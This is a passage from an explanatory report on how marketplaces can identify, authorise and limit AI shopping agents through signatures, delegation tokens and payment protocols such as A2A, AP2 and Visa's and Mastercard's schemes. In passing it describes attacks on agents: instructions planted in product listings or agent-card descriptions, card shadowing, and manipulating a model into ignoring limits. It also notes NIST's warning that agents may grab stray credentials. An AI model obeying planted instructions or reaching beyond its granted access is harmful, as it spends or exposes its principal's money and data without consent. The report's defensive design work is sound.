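A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster with a new domain can sign requests too. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the web's new identity layer to learning who is knocking but not whether to open the door.

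The signature is still useful for operators the marketplace has dealt with before, because the marketplace can keep a separate estimate of *p*, the probability that an agent is harmful, for each operator. If Shopper's agents have caused little trouble over 50,000 orders, a new agent with Shopper's signature is less likely to be harmful than one from a domain registered yesterday.

That estimate is only an average over all of Shopper's customers. A signature on a Muse request identifies Meta, not the person who gave Muse its instructions. When a service hosts agents for other businesses, the signature may also not identify the business. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans separate keys for its customers.

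Sharing a key among users protects their privacy, because a key that belonged to one person would let every site recognise that person. Meunier and Major therefore recommend keys that stand for a company or a role. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home doesn't have this protection. To sign requests, they would need their own web address for the key, which sites could use to track them.

Banning an operator affects all its customers, including, in Cloudflare's example, honest users who only want to order pizza. But if 1% of Shopper's customers are abusive, the marketplace's earlier figures imply that every thousand customers would bring in $1,980 and cause $5,000 in losses, so the marketplace would do better to block Shopper entirely. If it could identify abusive customers individually and stop each one after $100 of losses, the ten in every thousand would cost it only $1,000, leaving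 a net gain of $980.

### Acting against one account

The main principle of Cloudflare's November 2026 post on agents as intermediaries is that a website and its user should keep the same relationship and security duties when an agent comes between them, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The website should therefore be able to recognise the user and hold them accountable, as if they had visited in person. Cloudflare argues that sites can't simply block such agents once they make up most of the traffic, but doesn't say when that will happen.

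The post offers sites a tool for acting against one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. This tool, the *Hashed User ID*, was already part of Cloudflare's fraud-prevention service. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, describes it as a hash of the username that a visitor enters on a particular website. Suppose the accounting firm has an account at the marketplace and the toner agent logs in with it:

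1. Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic to the marketplace, recognises the login request and reads the username.
2. It turns the username into an ID that is always the same for this account on this website. Cloudflare does not store the username itself.
3. The marketplace sees the ID in its security records, together with details such as login locations and browsers.
4. If the account is abusive, the marketplace sets a rule to challenge or block that ID. Shopper's other customers have different IDs and can continue.

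Shopper doesn't have to cooperate, because the ID comes from the marketplace's own login page. But the marketplace gets no ID for an agent that browses or buys without logging in. It also can't tell which accounts belong to the same Shopper customer, so one abusive customer with ten marketplace accounts would have ten unrelated IDs. Blocking an ID would also shut out the accounting firm's staff when they log in themselves.

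A banned customer can open another account under a new username. Lee argues that creating believable accounts takes much more effort than changing IP addresses, particularly if the site also checks new sign-ups for disposable email addresses. This seems plausible, but the announcement has no data on how many banned users return.

The marketplace can already suspend an account by username without Cloudflare's help. The tool's main advantage is that it lets the marketplace combine the account with Cloudflare's network information and block the traffic before it reaches the marketplace's servers. Under Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, only business customers on the enterprise bot-management plan can use the feature, and they must switch it on. They pay nothing extra during early access, after which Cloudflare intends to sell the service more widely.

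Cloudflare also wants operators to pass on information about their users. In its November post, it sets out four levels of user identity and announces a coalition on "Trusted Agent Delegation", which will take proposals to standards bodies. It has not named the coalition's members. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling agents, so it would benefit commercially if sites relied on such checks.

### Anonymous tokens

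The Hashed User ID works only after a visitor logs in. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), an initiative aimed at visitors a site doesn't know. Its partners are Shopify and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge. They have committed to developing a protocol and submitting it for standardisation.

A PACT token would show that a person is involved without showing who it is. A website with good evidence that a user is a real person would issue tokens to that user's browser. The browser could later present one to another site, which would learn that a human was "in the loop" and might skip the CAPTCHA. The partners intend to prevent sites from using the tokens to identify people or track their browsing.

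The announcement does not specify the cryptography. An existing IETF design, Privacy Pass, shows how a site can check a token that nobody can link to the moment of issue. One version of it works like this:

1. The accountant's browser generates a random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. An issuing website, perhaps one where the accountant has long had an account, signs the disguised number.
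3. The browser removes the disguise. It now has a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen.
4. The marketplace checks the signature with the issuer's public key, and records the number so that nobody can use the token twice.

The marketplace learns that the accountant is one of the issuer's users, but not which one. The issuer knows the accountant but can't tell from the token where the accountant used it. This protection depends on how many users the issuer has, because a token from an issuer with only five users would narrow the search to five people.

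Because the tokens are anonymous, the marketplace also can't ban the person behind an abusive visit or recognise them when they return with a new token. The issuer can limit how many tokens each person receives, which would slow down someone who needs thousands of visits, but a fraudster who needs only one visit could use a genuine token. PACT would therefore be more useful for letting visitors browse a catalogue than for deciding whether to accept a $5,000 order on credit.

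The partners have commercial reasons for wanting this. Shopify's business depends on purchases, and its representative argued that every extra check can make a shopper abandon one. Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, advertised the benefits of using PACT on its own network. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) also highlights that phrase. Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox gave the public reason that growing automated traffic is driving sites towards paywalls, identity checks and invasive tracking.

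It isn't clear how well PACT would work for agents. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the tokens would cover authorised agents as well as people. But the announcement describes tokens that a user's own browser holds and presents, while the toner agent runs on Shopper's rented servers. The accounting firm would need a way to pass tokens to Shopper, and the marketplace would need some assurance that Shopper was using them only for that firm's tasks.

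## Showing whom an agent acts for and what it may do

Shopper's signature identifies the company that runs the toner agent, but it doesn't show that the accounting firm sent the agent or allowed it to spend money. The firm could give the agent the username and password for its marketplace account. The agent would then log in as if it were a member of staff, which is *impersonation*. The alternative is *delegation*, in which the agent presents its own identity and a grant from the firm that sets out what it may do.

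Impersonation is common because it works on almost any website without the site's cooperation. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats it as a new form of password sharing, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

A marketplace needs to know whom an agent acts for and what it may do when a customer disputes a purchase. Suppose a firm whose agent may spend up to $60 complains about a $400 toner order on its account. An employee may have placed the order and forgotten it, the agent may have ignored its limit, or a thief may have used the firm's password. If the agent logs in with that password, the marketplace's records could look much the same in all three cases. If the agent has its own identity and grant, the marketplace can tell from its records whether the agent placed the order and what the firm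 had allowed. If the agent did place the $400 order, the marketplace should have stopped it and will probably have to refund it. But if the order was for $55, the firm can hardly claim that it never gave permission. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for such records, which separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

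Delegation also lets the firm cut off the agent without changing the password that its staff use.

### OAuth and OpenID Connect

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a form of delegation that extends two widely used standards. The first, *OAuth 2.0*, lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. For example, a traveller might want an online calendar to read their itinerary from an airline:

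1. The calendar service sends the traveller to the airline's login page.
2. The traveller logs in there and agrees to let the calendar read the itinerary.
3. The airline gives the calendar service an *access token*, a string that its servers accept as evidence of this permission.
4. The calendar service presents the token whenever it needs the itinerary, even if the traveller is offline.

The calendar service never sees the traveller's password, and the token doesn't let it book or cancel flights.

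The second standard, *OpenID Connect*, adds a way to identify the user. An *OpenID Provider*, such as Google, checks the user's login and issues an *ID token*, a signed statement about the user that other sites can verify.

Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the holder to also sign with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, makes permissions more precise, so the firm could approve "one purchase of up to $60" instead of giving a general permission to buy.

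### Linking the user, the agent and the grant

South and colleagues' design uses three tokens:

| Token | Contents |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID Provider's signed statement about the user |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent, and optionally its documentation, capabilities and known limitations |
| Delegation token | The user's signed grant, with its limits, its expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn it, and references to the other two tokens |

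For the toner purchase, the firm's office manager would log in to an OpenID Provider and register the agent there. Shopper could also register the agent automatically when it creates it. The manager would then sign a delegation token that lets the agent buy up to $60 of toner until Friday, and the agent would present all three tokens to the marketplace.

The references can be hashes, which stop anyone from mixing tokens from different sources. If someone attached the firm's $60 grant to another agent's ID token, the hash in the grant would not match that token and the marketplace would reject it.

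The OpenID Provider also deals with the hardest step in checking a credential, finding someone the marketplace trusts to vouch for the signer. How useful that vouching is depends on what the provider has checked. South and colleagues would let the user's identity rest on an email account or something stronger. An email account shows only that someone controls the address, which may be enough for a prepaid order but is little use for collecting a debt.

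The design has drawbacks for users too. They may have to sign in separately for each service their agent visits, and the provider can see which services those are. South and colleagues suggest *verifiable credentials* as an alternative or an addition. An agent can show these directly to a site, revealing only the facts the site needs. But verifiable credentials have less mature software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient.

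### Turning an instruction into a limit

Users will usually state permissions in ordinary language. A language model can misread these permissions, and an attacker can manipulate it into ignoring them. South and colleagues therefore want conventional software to enforce the limits and a language model only to help write them. In their example, a user lets an agent read and change the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal rule that lists the project's folders and explicitly denies access to "financials2023". The user then checks the rule, corrects it if necessary and approves it. If an attacker later manipulates the agent into trying to open the financial folder, the file system will block access.

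The accounting firm might write, "Buy toner for our printer by Friday and don't spend more than $60." The rule could allow one order in the toner category, for at most $60 including tax and delivery, until 5 p.m. on Friday. The office manager needs to check the rule, because it is unclear from the sentence whether the $60 includes delivery or whether the agent may order twice. Once the manager has approved the rule, the marketplace's software can reject a $61 order without relying on an AI model's judgement.

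The requirement that the toner fit the printer would be harder to enforce. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks, which can be open-ended. They recommend strict rules for resources, with ordinary language as extra guidance on the task.

The manager may miss a conversion error in a long rule, or an attacker may insert text that leads the model to write a broader rule than the firm intended. South and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how reliably language models do the conversion.

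A correct rule works only where someone enforces it. If an agent shows the same $60 grant to two marketplaces, it could spend $60 at each, because neither knows about the other's order. The firm that issues the grant could prevent this by naming a single marketplace in it or by using a payment method with its own cap. It could also use a payment mandate, which ties permission to a particular purchase.

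The agent could also ask the manager to approve any unusual action, but this works less well as the number of requests grows. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one without looking.

### What is ready for use

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that existing standards already handle simple cases. OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0, works well within one *trust domain* (a set of systems that all accept the same authority) if the user is present while the agent acts. Examples include a company's agent using internal tools and a consumer connecting an AI assistant to an existing account.

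A marketplace could use this today for customers it already has. The office manager would log in at the marketplace and approve the agent's access, and the marketplace would issue the token itself. It would then know that a real customer had approved the agent, even if it knew nothing else about the agent.

The software behind an agent must normally register with a service before it can request a token. *Dynamic client registration* automates this, so an agent that the marketplace has never seen can obtain credentials without human involvement. South considers open registration a critical security flaw because it creates many anonymous clients. A marketplace that offers open registration should therefore give registration no weight when estimating *p*, the probability that an agent is harmful.

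The paper expresses less confidence about access across organisations. If the firm has no marketplace account and uses an OpenID Provider that the marketplace doesn't know, the marketplace has to decide whether to trust that provider. The two sides also need to agree on what the grant means. Reid and colleagues note that a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things in practice at different companies, even when they use the same format. An agent that clicks through the marketplace's ordinary web pages may never present a token, in which case token-based controls don't apply to it.

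### Sub-agents and revocation

Delegation becomes more complicated when an agent passes part of its task to another. If the toner agent hands the checkout to a payment agent run by a different company, the marketplace would have to verify both the firm's grant to the toner agent and the toner agent's grant to the payment agent, and confirm that the second grant is no broader than the first. The Decentralized Identity Foundation includes this narrowing, which it calls attenuation, among the things people need to share access safely. South's paper lists it as unsolved because chains of agents lack a clear mechanism for it.

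Checking each grant separately would still allow overspending. The toner agent could give two helpers $60 each, and both grants would be within the firm's limit, but together the helpers could spend $120. To prevent this, the firm's system would have to keep a running total, or the toner agent would have to divide the $60 between the helpers.

South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a task should first reply with a structured statement of how it interprets its permissions. In their example, a project-management agent asks another company's accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it interprets the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the project-management agent approves. This would expose a misunderstanding before it caused harm, but the project-management agent would still depend on the other company's systems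 to keep to the agreed limits.

Revocation is difficult because a signed token looks the same after the user has withdrawn it. The marketplace can check the token's status with the issuer each time, but this fails if the issuer is offline and lets the issuer see when the agent is active. Alternatively, the issuer can make tokens expire within minutes, so a withdrawn token soon stops working. South points out that long tasks may outlast their tokens, so agents need a safe way to renew them. When agents delegate to one another in a chain, the marketplace also has to check the original grant, or the payment agent could keep acting after the firm had dismissed the toner agent.

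### NIST's work and competing proposals

NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's approval. Their project would demonstrate existing standards inside companies. It initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and therefore the marketplace's problem, though later versions could cover agents that deal with the public.

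The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The demonstration is still at the planning stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term the page now uses for AI.)

In its August blog post, NIST recommended giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of its user. It acknowledged that this is harder with consumer agents, because a business has little control over how they identify themselves and may not be able to tell them from people. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token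 security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are written for government agencies and cloud providers, but a marketplace could borrow from them.

Standards for agents are unsettled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is developing a third, the AI Identity Management System. A marketplace that adopts one of these now may have to change its systems later.

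### A limit that changed during a negotiation

The server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, in which the buyer halved its agent's limit during the talks and the agent didn't recheck it, shows how a valid grant can produce an unauthorised deal. Suppose the agent carried a signed token that was valid for a week, and the final price was $15,000:

| Day | Event | Limit in the buyer's system | Limit in the agent's token |
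|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent checks its authority and starts negotiating | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wednesday | The buyer corrects the limit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Thursday | The agents agree on $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

On Thursday the token's signature is valid, the token has not expired, and the price is below the limit written in it, so checking the token alone would not show that the limit has changed. The marketplace could find out by asking the buyer's system for the current limit just before accepting the order. It could also ask whether the buyer had withdrawn the token, but that would work only if the buyer's system cancelled the old token when the limit changed.

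The buyer's agent could recheck its limit before it commits, but the marketplace can't see whether an unknown agent has done this. It is safer for the marketplace itself to check the limit with the buyer's system. If that system doesn't answer such queries, the marketplace could require tokens that expire within an hour. The agent would then have needed a new token by Thursday, and that token would have carried the $10,000 limit.

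The buyer might still lower the limit in the seconds between the check and the sale. The buyer's system could protect the order from such a change by reserving $15,000 for it when answering the marketplace. Reid and colleagues propose that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before committing, which the buyer's staff could review.

If nobody makes the check, the buyer may have to honour the deal. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think the agent was allowed to perform. A seller who relied on a signed $20,000 grant would have a good argument, though South and colleagues are unsure how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents.

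The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, might help the buyer. As South and colleagues describe it, a party may be able to avoid the consequences of an error if the other side skipped an agreed check that would have caught it. If the marketplace's terms required the seller to confirm the current limit and the seller didn't, the buyer could try this argument. It would be much weaker if the buyer's own agent had skipped the check. A court might also decide that an outdated limit isn't the kind of error the act covers.

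### What a valid grant leaves open

An agent may have permission to do a task that it can't do well. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an agent to recommend diagnoses through a medical portal. The agent has access to all the patient's records, but it can process only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the available information. The agent-ID token could list this limitation so that the portal prompts a person to review the video, but somebody would have to know about the limitation and report it honestly.

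An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. If an attacker plants instructions in a product listing, an agent authorized to spend $60 on toner might buy the wrong cartridge. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find stray credentials or exploit a weakness to gain more access.

A dishonest principal is a harder problem for the marketplace, because delegation tokens are designed to show that the principal agreed. A fraudster can open an account with an OpenID Provider, register an agent and sign a grant for $5,000 of goods, intending to dispute the charge after delivery. All three tokens would be genuine. Checking grants will therefore lower *p* substantially if most harmful agents act without their supposed principal's permission, but not if most of them act for fraudsters. The marketplace also needs its own spending limit, because a fraudster can write any figure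 in the grant.

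## What agent-to-agent and payment protocols check

The accounting firm's grant is useful only if Shopper's agent and the marketplace can exchange it in a format both support. Several new protocols define formats for finding a seller, placing an order and paying. Suppose the office manager asks the agent on Monday to buy toner for up to $60 by Friday, then goes on leave. The agent has to find the marketplace, identify itself, show that the manager approved the order and pay, all without her help.

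### Finding the seller

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies send tasks to one another. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026.

An agent that offers a service through A2A publishes an *agent card*, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where it accepts work. If the marketplace runs a sales agent, the toner agent reads the sales agent's card before ordering. The card describes only the agent that receives a task, so it gives the marketplace no information about the agent that sends one.

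An attacker can deceive the buyer at this step. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that orders go to the attacker. In another attack, the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions for the model that reads them.

Signing the card makes later changes detectable. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that spacing and the order of its entries don't matter, and signs the result. The toner agent's software repeats the conversion and tests the signature with the publisher's public key. But the signature can include the address where the software fetches that key, so an impostor can sign a false card and point to their own key. Ghumare writes that signing "fixes card integrity" but not identity. The buyer's side still has to decide whether it trusts the key's owner, and A2A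 has no standard registry to consult. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, signatures are optional, as is the field naming the company behind the agent.

### Identifying the caller

The marketplace's card also lists how callers must authenticate, for example with an OAuth token or an API key (a secret string the marketplace gives each customer). *A2A Protocol*, on ai-era.pages.dev, quotes the specification's requirement that A2A servers "MUST authenticate every incoming request" by the methods on their card.

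The caller has to obtain its credentials outside A2A, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains. The marketplace therefore makes the important decision about an unknown agent before the first A2A message, when it chooses who can have a key. If the only requirement is an email address, an authenticated request shows little more than that the caller met that requirement.

A2A is more helpful once a task has started. The sales agent can pause the task and ask for authorisation, which would let the marketplace confirm the firm's current limit just before the sale. Ghumare notes that the pause does not grant permission, and that an approval given during one pause must not carry over to later messages.

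The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools and data, so a marketplace could offer its search and checkout as MCP tools. MCP's November 2025 specification makes authorisation optional, and a server without it can accept any client. Servers that require authorisation use OAuth. A client the server has never seen can register automatically or give a web address where its developer has published a description of it. The user then logs in and approves the access. The server relies mainly on the user's account when it admits an unknown client, because the client's description of itself is not evidence that it is honest.

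According to Shopify's *Agent profiles and UCP negotiation*, when an agent calls Shopify's MCP shopping tools, Shopify reads a profile that the agent declares and works out which features the agent and the shop both support. This check establishes whether they are technically able to do business, but not whether the shop should trust the agent.

The profile format comes from the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers catalogues, checkout and orders. Public keys for checking signatures are optional in a profile. Under UCP's rules, only the owner of `example.com` can define features whose names begin with `com.example`. The specification describes this as a guarantee of "provenance, not trust".

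UCP's *Identity Linking Capability*, in the version dated 25 August 2026, lets an agent link to the user's account at the shop through OAuth. Linking gives the agent access to things like saved addresses and loyalty benefits, but agents can shop without it. A marketplace that wants to deal only with known customers has to add that rule itself.

### Signed permission for an order

The *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, covers the manager's approval and the payment. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two *mandates*, signed statements of what the user has approved. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods and the *payment mandate* covers the money. A mandate is *open* while it contains only conditions, and *closed* once it refers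 to a particular order.

The toner order would go through these steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the cartridges and sellers the manager would accept, and the other sets the $60 maximum. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. A *trusted surface*, such as a digital wallet or a secure screen in Shopper's app, shows the terms to the manager. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. It must be conventional software with no language model involved.
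3. The agent fills a cart at the marketplace, which signs the contents and price.
4. The agent creates two closed mandates that include a hash of the signed cart, and signs them with its own key.
5. The *credential provider*, which holds the firm's payment details, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the marketplace the token and the checkout mandates. The marketplace checks that the hash matches its cart and that the goods meet the manager's conditions.
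7. The payment processor checks that the token is valid for this order and takes the payment. The agent then receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If the manager were available, she could approve the finished cart herself, and the open mandates would be unnecessary. The marketplace can also require her approval of the cart when it can't tell whether an order meets her conditions.

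The $60 maximum is in the payment mandate, which is meant for the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The marketplace's check covers the goods and the seller. Unless the marketplace also processes the payment, it relies on other companies to enforce the limit.

The list of acceptable cartridges partly solves printer compatibility, because the marketplace can reject any product code that isn't on it. But the agent compiles the list, so the manager has to notice if it includes the wrong cartridge. The format is also unfinished in places. For instance, the specification defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50.

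### Whose signature is on the mandate

AP2 doesn't require anyone to enrol or approve the agent. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions that an agent will follow, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If an agent is authorised to buy a toner cartridge from a list for up to $60, a hijacker could make it choose the worst cartridge on the list, but the other parties should reject an order for anything off the list or over the limit.

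This protection depends on the manager having actually approved the terms, and AP2 provides two ways to establish this. In the *user credential* model, an outside issuer gives the firm a digital credential, and the marketplace trusts that issuer to ensure the manager saw and approved the terms. The same credential works with many agents, so the marketplace doesn't need to know Shopper. In the *trusted agent provider* model, Shopper collects the approval and signs the mandates with its own key. This is simpler, but the marketplace has to decide whether to trust each operator.

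For an agent from an unknown operator, only the user credential model adds much evidence. A dishonest operator using the other model could sign mandates that no customer had seen, and the signatures would be valid, so the marketplace would still have to decide whether to trust the operator.

Another risk is that an agent uses one mandate twice. The rules forbid it from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, but a hijacked agent may ignore them. AP2 suggests that conventional software check each closed mandate before the agent's key is used to sign it, though a dishonest operator could skip this check. The credential provider, card network or payment processor may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

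AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour, but the manager's would have to last from Monday to Friday, so it would have the same revocation problem as any other long-lived token.

According to the website-analysis company Lumar, AP2 was still in early pilots on 28 July 2026, with no verified production use by outside companies. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that AP2's protections apply only when the shop and the agent's operator both declare support, so a marketplace doesn't get them just by using UCP.

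### Approval by a card network

Visa and Mastercard approve individual agents, which AP2 does not do. To use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent must join Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme. Visa vets the agent for trustworthiness and reliability and gives it a unique signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to shops, and each shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes.

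The check at the shop is much like Web Bot Auth. Any operator can publish a Web Bot Auth key, but a Visa key shows that Visa has examined the agent, which should lower *p*, the probability that the agent is harmful. How much it lowers *p* depends on how many harmful agents Visa turns away. The marketplace can't tell this from the signature and can find out only by comparing losses from approved and unapproved agents over time.

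According to Visa's announcement, the request can also indicate that the agent wants to view or buy a particular product and include data that helps the shop recognise the customer.

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme works similarly. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, agents that Mastercard has certified send an ID token identifying the customer. The shop checks that the token comes from Mastercard and has not expired. It also checks that the token's one-time number matches the number in the signed request, so that nobody can attach one customer's identity to another agent's request. The marketplace therefore learns which customer the agent represents, which it cannot learn from Shopper's signature.

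Mastercard also forbids agents from using cards that a customer has saved at a shop, even when the agent has logged in to the customer's account. The agent must pay with a special token, so that the card's issuer knows an agent is making the purchase and can apply suitable risk checks. But the marketplace can apply the rule only to agents it recognises, and it may not recognise one that works in the manager's own browser.

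A network's approval doesn't guarantee that the customer is honest or rule out a stolen identity. Mastercard advises shops to guard against stolen identifiers by combining identity checks with behaviour analysis.

### Who bears the loss

When a cardholder successfully disputes an online purchase as unauthorised, the seller usually bears the loss, unless an extra check, such as a confirmation in the bank's app, has shifted it to the card's issuer. AP2 lets any party request such a check, but the manager would have to interrupt her leave to respond.

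The newer protocols mostly leave this arrangement in place. Under UCP, the business selling the goods is the *merchant of record*, meaning it owns the order and keeps the financial liability. AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks set rules on liability, but it doesn't set those rules or specify how to resolve disputes.

Mastercard and Google developed another record, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard released as open source in March 2026. It links the consumer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the result of the purchase. Mastercard presents it as evidence for disputes and labels it version 0.1.

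Signed mandates from a trustworthy issuer should largely settle a claim that the firm never approved an order. They don't help if the firm claims that the toner never arrived, because they record only what the firm approved. A fraudster who knows this will claim that the goods weren't delivered.

If false claims of the first kind caused half of the marketplace's losses and mandates defeated all of them, the marketplace would benefit as much as if it recovered half its losses by identifying offenders. The benefit would shrink as fraudsters switched to other complaints.

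### Payment as the condition of entry

A marketplace can avoid most of these questions if it receives the money first and nobody can take it back. The protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets software pay in this way inside an ordinary web request. Its name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". If the toner agent wanted a paid report on cartridge prices, the exchange would work as follows:

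1. The agent requests the report.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and an address for the payment.
3. The agent's software signs a payment, usually in a *stablecoin*, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar.
4. The agent sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
5. The server, or a payment service working for it, checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain. The server then sends the report.

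An agent paying through x402 needs no account, and the server doesn't learn who its principal or operator is. The firm can still set limits through mandates, as in a sample in AP2's documentation where an agent pays through x402 while the user is away.

Payment alone can justify admitting an agent when the seller has little else to lose. Suppose a seller charges one cent for a price lookup that costs 0.2 cents to provide. If a hostile agent can do no harm beyond using the service, the seller makes 0.8 cents on every lookup and has no financial reason to identify the agents paying for them.

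Now suppose that each hostile lookup causes 10 cents of damage, perhaps because the buyer copies the data and resells it. The seller still earns its 0.8-cent margin on that lookup, so its net loss *L* is 9.2 cents. The benefit *B* from an honest agent is 0.8 cents, so the break-even probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 9.2), or 8%. In general, this probability equals the margin divided by the damage. If the seller charged five cents, the margin would rise to 4.8 cents and the threshold to 48%, although some honest buyers would leave. Once the margin exceeds the damage, the seller gains by admitting everyone who pays.

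Physical goods can also be sold on this basis, but the buying firm then takes on the risk, because it has no card issuer to turn to if the toner doesn't arrive. The calculation includes only the seller's losses. A thief can pay in full from a stolen digital wallet and leave its owner with the loss, and a seller of dangerous chemicals shouldn't admit buyers merely because they have paid.

### Shared recognition and the first pilots

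An agent that Visa has approved isn't automatically acceptable to Mastercard or to a digital wallet. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun work on a *know-your-agent* framework, a common way to identify and verify agents that make purchases (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). They want card networks, wallets, agent companies and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents across payment systems. The work builds on each company's existing protocol and takes place through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

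Work on the framework is only starting with this announcement, so marketplaces can't use it yet. Each company also intends to keep its own approval and risk process. Even when the framework is finished, Mastercard might be able to see that Visa had approved an agent but not be obliged to accept the agent itself.

Daly (2026) reports in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* that Visa is running a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, whose software handles payments between businesses. When an agent starts an invoice payment that the buyer has approved, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate it, and BILL then completes the payment.

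The other pilot involves Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, and Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. In its first phase, now complete, a Hyundai Card agent managed the company's euro account under a signed mandate and could request currency trades. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate before Kinexys's own agent could carry out the trade, refuse it or refer it to a person.

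Both pilots are evidence that companies can check an agent's identity and authority during real business tasks. They are much weaker evidence about unknown agents, because the companies had already arranged to work together and the tasks were narrow. Daly concludes that the industry is still far from agents that choose suppliers, negotiate and pay on their own. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub, whom Daly interviewed, expects agent payments to need prior human approval until payment and anti-fraud systems widely include know-your-agent checks.

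### Where the trust decision ends up

The table compares what each protocol gives a marketplace that is deciding whether to serve the toner agent.

| Protocol | Operator known? | Principal known? | Limits stated? | Conduct record consulted? | Liability assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Only if the login method shows it | Only if the login method shows it | Depends on the login method | No | No |
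| MCP (November 2025) | Describes itself | If the server requires a login | OAuth permissions, if used | No | No |
| UCP (August 2026) | Profile, with optional keys | If the user links an account | Through AP2, if both sides support it | No | Seller keeps it |
| AP2 0.2 | Only if the operator signs the mandates | Approval verified, but not necessarily a name | Yes | No | No, but provides evidence |
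| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, approved by Visa | If the request includes customer data | States interest in a product | Vetting before approval | Left to card rules |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes, certified by Mastercard | Yes, through an ID token | Through Verifiable Intent, if used | Certification before entry | Left to card rules, with evidence from Verifiable Intent |
| x402 | No | No | Only the price of the request | No | No, and payment is final |

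The open protocols in the table leave platforms to decide which agents to trust. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* says that sellers may want to work only with trusted agents, but leaves the details to the commerce protocol. UCP, the commerce protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, lets a shop check where a claim comes from, but the shop must decide whether to believe it.

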